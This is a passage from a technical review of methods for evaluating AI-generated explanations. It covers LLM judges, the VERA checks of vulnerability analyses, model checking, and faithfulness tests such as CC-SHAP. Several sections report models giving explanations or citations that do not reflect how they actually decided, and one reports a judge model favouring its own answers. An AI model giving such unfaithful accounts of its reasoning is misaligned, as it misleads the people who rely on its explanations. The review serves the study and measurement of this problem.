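- **Outcome:** whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons and nothing else.
- **Quality:** how good the explanation is overall for the person who was refused.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
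| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The AUROCs measure how well each rating separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't. The low values for correctness are not entirely due to judge error, since a judge that calls the housing explanation true is right. But the correctness ratings were also poor at identifying explanations that cited a triggered reason, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56, and the judges rated nearly every explanation correct.

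The quality ratings look almost as good as the outcome ratings, but apparently this is partly because the outcome question came first in the same prompt. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 of the same explanations with one question per prompt, its AUROC stayed at 0.97 for outcome but fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for quality.

The outcome question closely restates the definition of recourse validity, and the judge had all the rules it needed to work out the answer. An evaluator of security explanations could similarly ask whether the vulnerability would disappear if the programmer changed only the operation blamed in the explanation. The `sprintf` explanation should fail that test. But the judge would have to understand the program well enough to predict the effect of a change, so its AUROC might not reach 0.97. Even with complete rules, Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, and Arunkumar could tell the good judges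 from the bad one only because the exact answers were available.

Recourse validity is also a limited measure of a good explanation, because it gives credit for naming the right facts even if the suggested change is wrong. Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to tell people exactly what to change, then ran the decision program with those changes. The advice succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the explanations had recourse validity. Recourse validity differs from completeness too. About 23% of the explanations that gave recourse left out part of the grounds for refusal, while a complete explanation gives no practical recourse if the refusal rests on something like citizenship. An auditor who wants every ground for a decision should therefore ask a different question from an applicant who wants to reverse it.

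### Using criteria from experts

A general instruction to grade an explanation leaves the choice of criteria to the judge. Havaldar and colleagues supplied experts' criteria in their benchmark, T-FIX. To save the experts' time, they had an OpenAI research tool draft a list of criteria from the literature for each of seven tasks. The experts then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and revised the list until they were satisfied. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 increases a patient's risk.

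To apply the criteria, GPT-5-mini splits an explanation into separate claims, removes those that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion. It then grades each group's alignment with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). The grouping matters because some criteria require several facts together. For example, one standard definition used in sepsis diagnosis requires at least two abnormal signs, so a fever alone does not meet it.

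The final score is the average over all claims, counting removed ones as 0. If two of five claims align completely, one partially and two not at all, the explanation scores 0.5. This formula penalises irrelevant claims but not omissions. An explanation with one fully aligned claim scores 1, even though a good explanation usually draws on three to five criteria, as Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge. They measure coverage only across a whole dataset.

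A high score also doesn't mean the verdict is correct. In most of the comparisons, a model's alignment with the experts' criteria had little or no significant correlation with its accuracy. The score is most useful for finding explanations that rely on things an expert would ignore.

The doctoral students who checked the 35 validation examples were also authors of the paper. For each step, they saw GPT-5-mini's output and marked it as accurate (1), partly accurate or borderline (0.5) or wrong (0):

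| Step | Items checked | Average accuracy | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 35 explanations | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 claims | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Grading alignment | 211 claims | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Because borderline items earn half a point, an average of 0.92 could mean that only about 85% of the grades were fully accurate. The modest kappas for filtering and alignment show that the annotators often disagreed about which outputs were faulty, although kappa tends to be low when most items get the same mark. The annotators also saw the judge's grade first, which may have biased them towards it, a problem the TREC study shared.

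The specialists reviewed 10 to 20 claims from each dataset themselves and largely agreed with GPT-5-mini's grades, but they objected to some. One claim treated a decline in brightness across all wavelengths as support for a particular type of supernova. GPT-5-mini graded it as complete, but the specialists considered it partial because many short-lived objects in the sky fade in this way. In a task about politeness, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to the claim that the word "we" showed solidarity, although "we" referred to an institution in that sentence. In both cases, GPT-5-mini had the specialists' criteria but misjudged whether the claim met them.

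The judge was also sometimes too strict. On maps of matter in the universe, GPT-5-mini gave only partial credit to a claim about dense structures that the specialists considered fully aligned. Such cases are a good reason to have specialists review a judge's grades as well as its criteria. The published interviews describe these disagreements but don't give an agreement rate for each field, so it is unclear how often the judge disagrees with the specialists.

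### Leniency

LLM judges often pass explanations that people would reject. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) compared three LLM judges with 12 people who had a background in software engineering, most of them graduate students. The participants read 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test, along with a short description of the real cause, and passed or failed each explanation on four criteria. The judges (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) graded each explanation 12 times, which gave 288 pairs of labels per judge and criterion. The last two columns average the three judges.

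| Criterion | Passed by participants | Passed by judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% |

The judges were much more lenient than the participants about clarity and brevity. Porbeck and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that LLM judges are a reliable proxy for people on every criterion except brevity. A judge that passed every explanation would agree with the participants 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, at least as often as the real judges did on average. Grok-4.1-fast did pass everything for useful next steps, and its 90% agreement on that criterion was the highest of the three judges. Kappas calculated from the published shares lie between about −0.02 and 0.16, so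 the judges agreed with individual participants hardly more than chance would predict.

The sample contained few or no bad explanations, so this doesn't show that the judges can't recognise one. The published consistency figures imply that at least half of the participants passed each of the 24 explanations on every criterion except brevity. A fair test of recall would need explanations that most people reject.

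Porbeck and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the scores are informative. They gave explanations to models that had to repair the bugs. In the experiments that combined three kinds of debugging material, DeepSeek-V3.2's repairs passed the test 89% of the time with explanations from the top quarter of scores and 34% with those from the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, the rate was 50%. However, the total score also included automatic measures of readability and references to the code. The debugging material also differed between attempts, so better material could have improved the explanation and the repair separately.

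If a lenient judge still rates better explanations higher, the evaluator can easily correct for the leniency by raising the pass mark. This would work for GPT-6 Luna's outcome ratings in Arunkumar's experiment, but not for its correctness ratings, which hardly separate useful explanations from useless ones at any pass mark. It also can't be done when the judge gives only a pass or fail. Not every judge is lenient, however, and the GPT-5 judge with a reference mostly erred by rejecting sound explanations.

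A judge can also be more lenient towards some models than others. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges and medical specialists compared answers to real clinical questions. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, even though the judges did not know which model had written which answer. Its ranking of the systems had an average Kendall's tau of −0.20 with the specialists' ranking. The average was 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

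These were answers, not explanations of verdicts. Self-preference also doesn't appear in every study. In Arunkumar's experiment, leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005, perhaps because the judges were answering a narrow question about the rules. In the clinical study, combining several judges into a jury did not solve the problem, and the jury's tau was −0.07. Averaging reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, but it can't remove a bias they share.

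## Breaking an explanation into claims a program can check

An LLM judge has to work out what an explanation claims before it can grade the claims. If the claims are simple and the right data are available, a program can test them directly. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) had a small language model explain loan-risk scores. The model received the four most influential factors for each applicant, with an estimate of how far each had raised or lowered the risk. They propose checking whether the explanation names only factors from this list, gets their directions right, and mentions the most important one.

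In one reported audit, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 a year wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture plans. According to the estimates, all three lowered the risk, and age wasn't on the list. The explanation also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. It reads well but fails all three checks. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the checks compare the text only with the estimates, which can also be wrong.

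A loan score depends on a short list of factors, but an explanation of a software vulnerability can refer to any line of code and to the order of events. Hu and colleagues therefore have the model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. Their system, VERA, tests the record in eight stages.

### The record and the eight stages

The record has four parts:

- **Scope:** the variables that matter and the memory operations in the code.
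- **Trace:** the order of the operations, the path on which each one occurs, and how it changes the state of the memory. A path is one route through the code's branches.
- **Property audit:** whether the model found each type of vulnerability.
- **Conclusion:** "vulnerable" or "safe".

The trace relies on a simple account of memory. A program *allocates* a block of memory when it needs space and *frees* the block when it is done. It reaches the block through a *pointer*, a variable that holds the block's address, and *dereferences* the pointer to read or write the data there. VERA treats each block as unallocated, allocated or freed, and defines memory vulnerabilities by these states. A double free, for example, is an attempt to free a block that is already freed. A memory leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to a block that is still allocated.

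In the earlier use-after-free example from Hu and colleagues, the model wrongly assumed that `cache_remove` frees a cache entry. Its record and the code therefore differ from the second step on:

| Step | What the code does | What the record claims |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the entry | Makes `e` point to the entry | The same |
| Call `cache_remove` | Deletes a key from an index | Frees `e` |
| Lower the counter `e->refs` | Uses `e` legitimately | Uses `e` after it was freed |
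| If the counter is zero, free the memory | Frees the entry's name and then the entry | Nothing |
| Write `e->name` to a log | Uses freed memory, the actual bug | Nothing |

The next table shows what each stage tests and whether the record passes. Hu and colleagues describe the three failures, and the passes follow from the stages' rules.

| Stage | What it tests | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
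| Scope | The record lists the relevant variables and operations and invents none | Program | Fails: two frees and the later use are missing |
| Assumptions | Claims rest on the code, not on names, comments or conventions | LLM | Fails: nothing in the code shows `cache_remove` freeing `e` |
| Paths | The record declares every path that the trace mentions | Program | Passes |
| Dead code | No step relies on code that can never run | Program | Passes |
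| Trace coverage | The trace includes all listed operations on the variables it follows | Program | Passes, because the missing operations are not on the list |
| State changes | Each operation has the claimed effect, in the right order | Program | Fails: no operation justifies the change to "freed" |
| Aliases | Two pointers to the same block always change state together | LLM | Passes |
| Verdict | The analysis supports the verdict | Mostly program | Passes |

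The program stages are *deterministic*, meaning they always return the same result for the same record and code. They use a parser, a tool that breaks code into its grammatical parts. The verdict stage also makes one LLM call to compare the model's written justification with the trace.

This record passes the verdict stage because its verdict follows from its claims. If `cache_remove` did free the entry, the next line would be a use-after-free and the code would be vulnerable. The mistake shows up only when a stage compares the record with the code.

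VERA works on an extract of a project and doesn't compile it, which limits what VERA can check. It recognises explicit calls to standard functions such as `malloc` and `free`, but only gives a warning for operations hidden inside other functions. A claim that fails a stage may still be true. To rule out a leak, for example, a reader has to know that the program releases a resource on every path, including paths that continue outside the extract. If a record lists a release that isn't in the extract, VERA flags it, although the release may be elsewhere in the project.

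### Tests with seeded errors

To measure VERA's recall, Hu and colleagues inserted known mistakes, or *seeded errors*, into records written by Claude Sonnet 5. They made 13 kinds of change, such as deleting an operation, reversing two state changes or flipping the verdict, and produced 2,768 altered records. Three LLM judges examined the same records with the same eight questions. The table gives the share of seeded errors that the responsible stage flagged, as a range across five vulnerability types.

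| Stage | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.53–0.68 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Assumptions | 0.20–1.00 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.32–0.61 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Paths | 1.00 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.42–0.64 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Dead code | 0.44–0.91 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.22–0.55 | 1.00 |
| Trace coverage | 0.59–0.71 | 0.10–0.44 | 0.63–0.79 | 0.94–1.00 |
| State changes | 1.00 | 0.00–0.50 | 0.62–0.91 | 1.00 |
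| Aliases | 0.17–1.00 | 0.00–0.33 | 0.17–0.75 | 0.50–1.00 |
| Verdict | 1.00 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.75–0.94 | 0.89–1.00 |

VERA found every seeded error in path references, state changes and verdicts, and its program stages raised false alarms on at most 5% of the records with other errors. Its recall for scope errors was lower, partly because it avoids hard failures for operations it can't confirm. For trace coverage, the paper's text gives a recall of 91.5%, but its table shows 59% to 71%.

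The ranges for assumptions and aliases are wide because recall depends on which LLM VERA uses in those two stages. For assumptions, recall was 0.20 to 0.47 with GPT-4.1, 0.41 to 0.55 with DeepSeek-V3 and at least 0.90 with Mistral Large. Recall for aliases varied similarly, although few records had any aliases to alter. In these stages VERA is itself an LLM judge answering a narrow question, and it did about as well as the judges it was compared with.

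The perfect scores are weaker evidence about real mistakes than they seem, because Hu and colleagues designed the seeded errors around the same categories as the stages. For example, one kind of seeded change makes the trace refer to a path that the record never declared, which is what the path stage checks for. When three LLMs listed the errors in unaltered records, about 91% of the path errors they named were vague branch conditions, and the description of the path stage includes no test for vagueness. Some of the seeded changes also made conditions vague, so either the stage does more than the paper describes or the reported recall excludes those changes.

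Mistral Large did better than VERA on scope and trace coverage, which both depend on detecting omissions. Hu and colleagues attribute its high recall to excessive flagging. The false-alarm rates support this for paths, dead code and verdicts, where Mistral wrongly flagged 9% to 26% of records, but not for scope, trace coverage or state changes, where it wrongly flagged at most 2%. However, the scoring left out problems already present in the unaltered records, which may hide a tendency to flag everything. Mistral reported a gap in the trace for 97% of ordinary free-form explanations.

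### Why omissions are hard to see in prose

VERA's parser finds the missing steps in the use-after-free record by listing the calls to `free` in the code and looking for each one in the record. Two are missing, and the program reports them however convincing the rest of the record is. An LLM judge could do the same, but it would first have to list the calls in the code itself. If it starts from the explanation, it reads a plausible series in which each step leads to the next, and nothing in the text points to the missing steps.

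The seeded errors don't test this directly, because the LLM judges also read structured records. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) offers better evidence from logic puzzles. An LLM translates each step of a written solution into formal logic, and a theorem prover tests whether the step follows from the premises it cites. In one solution, a model drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. The prover rejected the step, but LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

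Prose can also make a judge too strict. Another solution combined several inferences in a single valid step. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected the step when acting as the judge, but the step passed when the same model only translated it and left the decision to the prover.

Unlike VERA, this method has a comparison with human graders:

| Method | Agreement with annotators on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
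|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77% | 71% |
| Best result from any LLM judge | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with the prover | 99% | 95% |

The judges did worse even though they had reference solutions. The four annotators were graduate students and co-authors of the paper, so they weren't independent, but there is little room for opinion about whether a step follows from given premises.

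The puzzles suit a theorem prover because they state every premise a solution needs, whereas ordinary explanations leave many premises out. For example, "Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 18 in 2023" relies on a rule about ages and birth years that is too obvious to write down. In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), an LLM supplies such premises before a logic solver checks each step. A second LLM call judges whether the premises are acceptable.

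The method verified only 45% of the explanations for logic puzzles, 25% for biomedical questions and 15% for questions about tax law, although about 80% of the answers in each group were correct. In the biomedical set, 84% of the verified explanations had a correct answer, and the published figures imply about 80% for the rest. Some of the rejections were surely correct. Others probably occurred because the translation failed or the LLM missed a premise, and an evaluator would have to read the explanations to tell which were which.

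### Error rates behind correct and incorrect verdicts

Hu and colleagues also ran VERA's program-based stages on unaltered records from six models. They compared the error rates for correct and incorrect verdicts:

| Stage | Verdict correct | Verdict incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
| Paths | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | 0% | 0% |
| Trace coverage | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | 39% | 39% |
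| Verdict | 64% | 59% |

The rates differ by at most five percentage points, and where they differ, explanations for correct verdicts have slightly more errors. If VERA's flags are right, discarding every wrong verdict would not reduce the error rates in the remaining explanations. A verdict match can do even less, because it doesn't use the true label. If it used only the conclusion, it would also miss most of the contradictions in the last row, which are between the conclusion and the model's own analysis.

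The flat rates could have other causes. An omitted operation may have nothing to do with the vulnerability, in which case VERA flags a real gap that doesn't affect the verdict. The flags may also be wrong.

Hu and colleagues found that models often make the same mistake on a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Both versions had the same scope error in at least 44% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected if the errors were unrelated. The researchers conclude that models react to familiar patterns in the code. But the two versions are nearly identical, so a parser that misreads an unusual construction would also flag an error in both.

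Expert review could help distinguish between these explanations, but Hu and colleagues report no expert check of VERA's flags on naturally occurring errors. Their two security experts graded free-form explanations, not VERA's findings. The closest substitute is the exercise in which three LLMs listed the errors in 3,000 unaltered records without seeing VERA's categories. Nearly all of the 41,365 errors they listed fit one of the eight categories. This supports the choice of categories but doesn't show that any particular flag is correct.

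The three LLMs' counts also varied widely. GPT-4.1 flagged 152 contradictions between the analysis and the verdict, Mistral Large 422 and DeepSeek-V3 2,205. GPT-4.1's count amounts to at most 5% of the records, while VERA's verdict stage flagged about 60% in its own audit. GPT-4.1 may have missed many because the prompt was open-ended. When asked directly about the seeded contradictions, it found at least 86% of them. VERA may also count mismatches that a security expert would consider harmless.

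### Does a free-form judge miss 87% of errors?

Hu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges miss 87% of the reasoning flaws that VERA detects. The figure comes from comparing VERA with a judge that read each free-form explanation as a whole. The comparison treated VERA's flags as correct, so it counted a miss whenever VERA flagged a flaw that wasn't there and the judge rightly raised no objection.

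The two methods also examined different texts. The detection model wrote a free-form explanation for the judge and a structured record for VERA, and a mistake in one need not appear in the other. In one record, Claude Sonnet 5 described a pointer being set to null (pointing to nothing) and dereferenced in the next step, then declared the code free of null dereferences. The free-form judge found no fault and wrote that the analysis "correctly describes the bug". The paper presents this as a judgment on the same record, but its design gives this judge only the free-form text, so the judge was right if that text described the bug.

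The record format may cause some of the errors. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models to answer reasoning questions in structured formats such as JSON. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 9 percentage points on average in six open-weight models, while most of the newer commercial models lost no accuracy when the prompt merely requested the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that a Claude Haiku model lost 36 points with one JSON format, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost none. Most of the models that VERA audited have open weights, and one of them, Nemotron, failed to produce a usable record about a quarter of the time.

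Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely and then convert the result. VERA could use the same approach, but the conversion might add or remove mistakes, and the audit would still not cover the text people read.

The 87% figure is also hard to reproduce from the published tables. With GPT-4.1 as the free-form judge, both methods found an error in 32% of cases and they disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA alone had found the error in every disagreement, the judge would have missed 61 of every 93 cases in which VERA found an error, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek-V3 and 59% for Mistral Large. The 87% may come from counting errors at each stage separately, since adding up the stage rates gives a miss rate of about 89%.

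The judges' instructions made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues gave the judges the same free-form explanations but asked about all eight kinds of error, the judges missed at most 8% to 20% of the cases that VERA had flagged, but they also objected to almost everything they were shown.

VERA also found an error in more than 90% of the records in this comparison. A judge that rejected every explanation would have a miss rate of zero. The high base rate also weakens the result that VERA found reasoning errors in 98% of the safe functions that all six models had wrongly called vulnerable. Because VERA flags so many records, an analyst learns little from a flag alone and has to read the objection. The objection is still useful because it identifies the stage and the claim, so the analyst can go straight to the line in question.

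### An exact standard from model checking

In some settings, a program can calculate the right answer without relying on the explanation or on a person. The eligibility rules in Arunkumar's study of refusals made this possible. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) does this for sequences of decisions, where each action changes the situation for the next.

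Their LLMs explain a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in every state. In one test environment, the agent must cross a slippery 4-by-4 grid without falling into a hole. An action may not have its intended effect, so an explanation of a move depends on probabilities that are hard to judge by eye.

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates these probabilities exactly. The method needs a complete formal model of the environment, with every state, every action and the chance of each result. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model checker computes

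$$Q(s,a) = \text{the probability of reaching the goal after taking } a \text{ in } s \text{ and acting optimally from then on}$$

The best action is the one with the highest $Q$. Suppose moving right has a value of 0.82 and moving down has a value of 0.64. The claim that moving down is the safest route to the goal would then be false. The same method identifies dead ends, from which the agent cannot reach the goal, and bottlenecks, which every successful route must pass through. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the checker blocks every move out of it and calculates whether the agent can still reach the goal.

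Gross and Spieker turned these facts into ten kinds of question, such as which action is worst or which of two states is safer. They asked up to 20 of each kind in seven environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a stock-trading task and a dam that has to keep its water level within limits. They favoured questions that looked difficult, for instance because two options had nearly equal values. The average scores were:

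| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Results varied with the environment. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle but 0.59 on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53. Across all models, the hardest questions were whether a group of states contained a dead end and which action was worst. A model that can't recognise the worst action is unlikely to explain correctly why a policy avoided it.

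Gross and Spieker describe the scores as the share of tests passed, but some answers must have received partial credit. Random guesses would almost never equal an exact probability, yet they scored about 0.54 on the questions that required one. Several categories also seem to include very few cases, since random answers scored exactly 0 or 1 in them. The ranking of the three models is probably right, but small differences within an environment mean little.

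The standard is much stronger than VERA's flags because it doesn't depend on the text under test. It also covers less, since the LLMs answered short questions in a fixed format and nobody graded a written explanation. The questions were about the best possible behaviour in each environment, but a real policy may act differently. Gross and Spieker regard correct answers as necessary but not sufficient for a sound explanation.

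Most explanations concern situations without a complete formal model. Nobody can list every state of a patient or a company and the exact probability of each outcome, and even some simulated environments are too large to check exhaustively. Gross and Spieker suggest that scores from small environments indicate how far to trust the same LLMs where no exact answer exists. Failing the simple questions is plausibly a reason to distrust an LLM on harder ones, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because the prompt can state all the rules of the seven environments, whereas a doctor or a loan officer has to decide without a complete set of rules.

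## Whether the explanation reflects how the model decided

Suppose a model refuses a loan application and explains that the applicant missed four payments last year. Her file confirms this, and the bank's rules treat it as sufficient grounds for refusal. The verdict stated in the explanation matches the model's prediction, and a loan officer would approve the explanation. But the model may have refused her because of her postcode, in which case it might also refuse a neighbour with a perfect record. The explanation would then be true but unfaithful. Its text would be the same if the model had relied on the missed payments, so neither comparing the verdicts nor having an expert read the explanation can show which reason the model used.

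### What a reader can judge

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not rate faithfulness, because their ratings measure plausibility. They also reject comparing explanations with human-provided labels, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to give the model's bad reason and would score poorly against the right one.

"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) rejects using people's decisions to test whether an explanation reflects how the model decided. Its hypothetical example is a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

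The argument is convincing for a reader who has only the explanation, but reviewers often know more. If an explanation cites missed payments and the file contains no payment history, the model can't have found them there. This is a good reason to suspect that the explanation doesn't reflect how the model decided, but it isn't proof. The model may have wrongly assumed a payment history and acted on it, in which case the explanation would be false but would still reflect how the model decided.

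A reader can also compare several answers. In the car dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, the model stated a principle and then broke it when the men and women changed places, so the principle did not determine its choices. In each case, the useful evidence comes from the model's input or its behaviour elsewhere, and researchers can collect it systematically by experimenting on the model.

### Changing the input

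An evaluator who suspects that the postcode affected the decision can change the postcode and run the model again. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) built an automatic test on this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. A program inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If the prediction changes but the new explanation mentions none of the inserted words, the program counts the explanation as unfaithful.

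In one example, a model had to compare the sentence "A tall person in a suit" with a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered that the description neither confirmed nor ruled out the sentence, and explained that not all men are tall. When the program changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". That answer is right, but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", was still about height, even though adding the colour had changed the answer.

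The test found such omissions in 31% to 59% of all cases, depending on the model and dataset. The models were small even for 2023, and the figures aren't an estimate of how often explanations are unfaithful in general. The program tried only four positions per input with four candidates at each, and a longer search would probably have found more omissions. The choice of words also affects the results. For one model, random words changed the prediction in 39% of cases, and the explanation left them out in 60% of those. Words from a trained editing model changed 57% of predictions, and the explanation left them out in 46% of those. Random words therefore gave a higher omission rate among changed predictions but a lower rate across all cases (23% against 26%).

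Sun, who still uses the test in 2026, notes that an unchanged prediction gives no information about faithfulness. When the prediction does change, the new word may have led the model to rely on a different part of the input. An explanation that cites only that part is faithful but fails the test because it leaves out the new word. An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes.

The program also looks for the exact word, so "the colours differ" would fail in the suit example. One of the researchers read 800 cases and found no paraphrases, but newer models probably paraphrase more.

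In a second test, Atanasova and colleagues turned the explanation into a new input. One model's explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers asked whether "They are having a chat" follows from "People are talking", the model's answer was yes. The researchers found such contradictions in 8% to 10% of cases on this task and in 23% to 40% on a common-sense task.

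### Removing the evidence

If the model relied on the missed payments, deleting them from the file should change its answer. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because the model may have relied on the payments the first time and on another sufficient reason once they were gone.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this type. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) decided whether two database records describe the same thing, for instance whether a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are the same camera. The study covered ten datasets and three prompt styles. With each answer, the model also scored the importance of every field or word.

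The researchers deleted the 10% of features with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the F1 score of the model's answers each time. Their measure of faithfulness was the area under the resulting curve. If the highest-scoring features are the ones the model relies on, F1 falls quickly and the area is small.

For whole fields, the average area was 0.15 to 0.24 for ChatGPT-5, 0.18 to 0.23 for Claude and 0.21 to 0.32 for Llama, depending on the prompt. Two external methods, CERTA and LEMON, estimate importance by altering the records and observing how the answers change. On ChatGPT-5, the average area was 0.03 for CERTA and 0.08 for LEMON.

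The models also had to suggest changes that would reverse their own answers. Claude's suggestions for whole fields worked in 79% to 83% of cases. CERTA's worked in 100%, partly because it is designed to keep altering a record until the answer changes.

The models' importance scores were also unstable. Claude's rankings of the fields under different prompts had an average Kendall correlation of 0.31 to 0.37. When a model scored single words instead of fields, the field ranking implied by those scores had almost no correlation with the ranking it gave directly (averages of 0.02 to 0.09).

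The conclusion that these self-explanations are less faithful than the external methods is probably right, but the exact figures need caution:

- **F1 depends on the true labels.** If a model is wrong because of one misleading field, deleting that field can correct the answer and raise F1. A faithful explanation of the error then gets a worse score, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.
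- **Some results look like copying errors.** For changes to whole fields, ChatGPT-5 and Llama have identical published success rates in all 30 combinations of dataset and prompt.

The models explained their decisions with scores and altered records, so the study is only indirect evidence about explanations in prose. It does suggest a use for unreliable explanations. Teofili and colleagues used the models' own scores to choose which features an external method should examine first. This was nearly as accurate as the full search and used a tenth to a hundredth of the text processing.

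### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and then search for sources to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that such citations are unfaithful by design, however well the sources support the text. An evaluator can tell this from a description of the system, without reading any answers. Other systems retrieve documents first and write the citations together with the answer, so the model may have used the documents it cites, but this isn't guaranteed.

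Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second type, Cohere's Command R+. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. If the model now cited that document for the same phrase, they took it as a sign that the model was matching words to find a source for an answer it already had.

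| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document it had not cited before | 57% |
| Document it had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often the model cited a planted phrase, not how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The added phrase might also make a relevant document a reasonable source, for example by naming the largest penguin in a document that already describes it. The 12% for random documents is therefore the clearest evidence of word matching, though it comes from only one model.

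### Comparing what influences the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces *CC-SHAP*, a measure that compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. CC-SHAP uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. To calculate these values, a program hides different combinations of input words and records how the probability of the output changes when it restores each word.

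In an invented example, a loan file contains only two facts, and the model's probability of answering "refuse" depends on which of them it can see:

| Visible facts | Probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Missed payments | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Showing the missed payments raises the probability by 0.20 if the postcode is hidden and by 0.10 if it is visible, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.15. For the postcode, the increases are 0.40 and 0.30, and the average is 0.35. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80. Dividing each value $\phi_j$ by the sum of their absolute sizes gives the contribution ratios:

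$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} \qquad r_{\text{payments}} = 0.3 \qquad r_{\text{postcode}} = 0.7$$

The program repeats the calculation for every word of the explanation and averages the ratios. Suppose the explanation is "She missed payments":

| Word of the explanation | Ratio for missed payments | Ratio for postcode |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| missed | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| payments | 1.0 | 0.0 |
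| Average | 0.9 | 0.1 |

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the ratios for the answer and those for the explanation:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.7^2}\,\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.49$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. If the explanation had drawn on the two facts in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6, the score would be 0.98. Each additional input word doubles the number of combinations, so for real texts the program tests only a random sample of them. Parcalabescu and Frank needed about four minutes per example.

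The measure tracks which inputs influence the explanation, not what the explanation says about them. The sentence "Her postcode played no part" probably depends heavily on the postcode, so it could get a high score even though it is false.

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, applied CC-SHAP to three models on 20 phishing emails and 20 legitimate ones:

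| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| WizardLM-2 (7B) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

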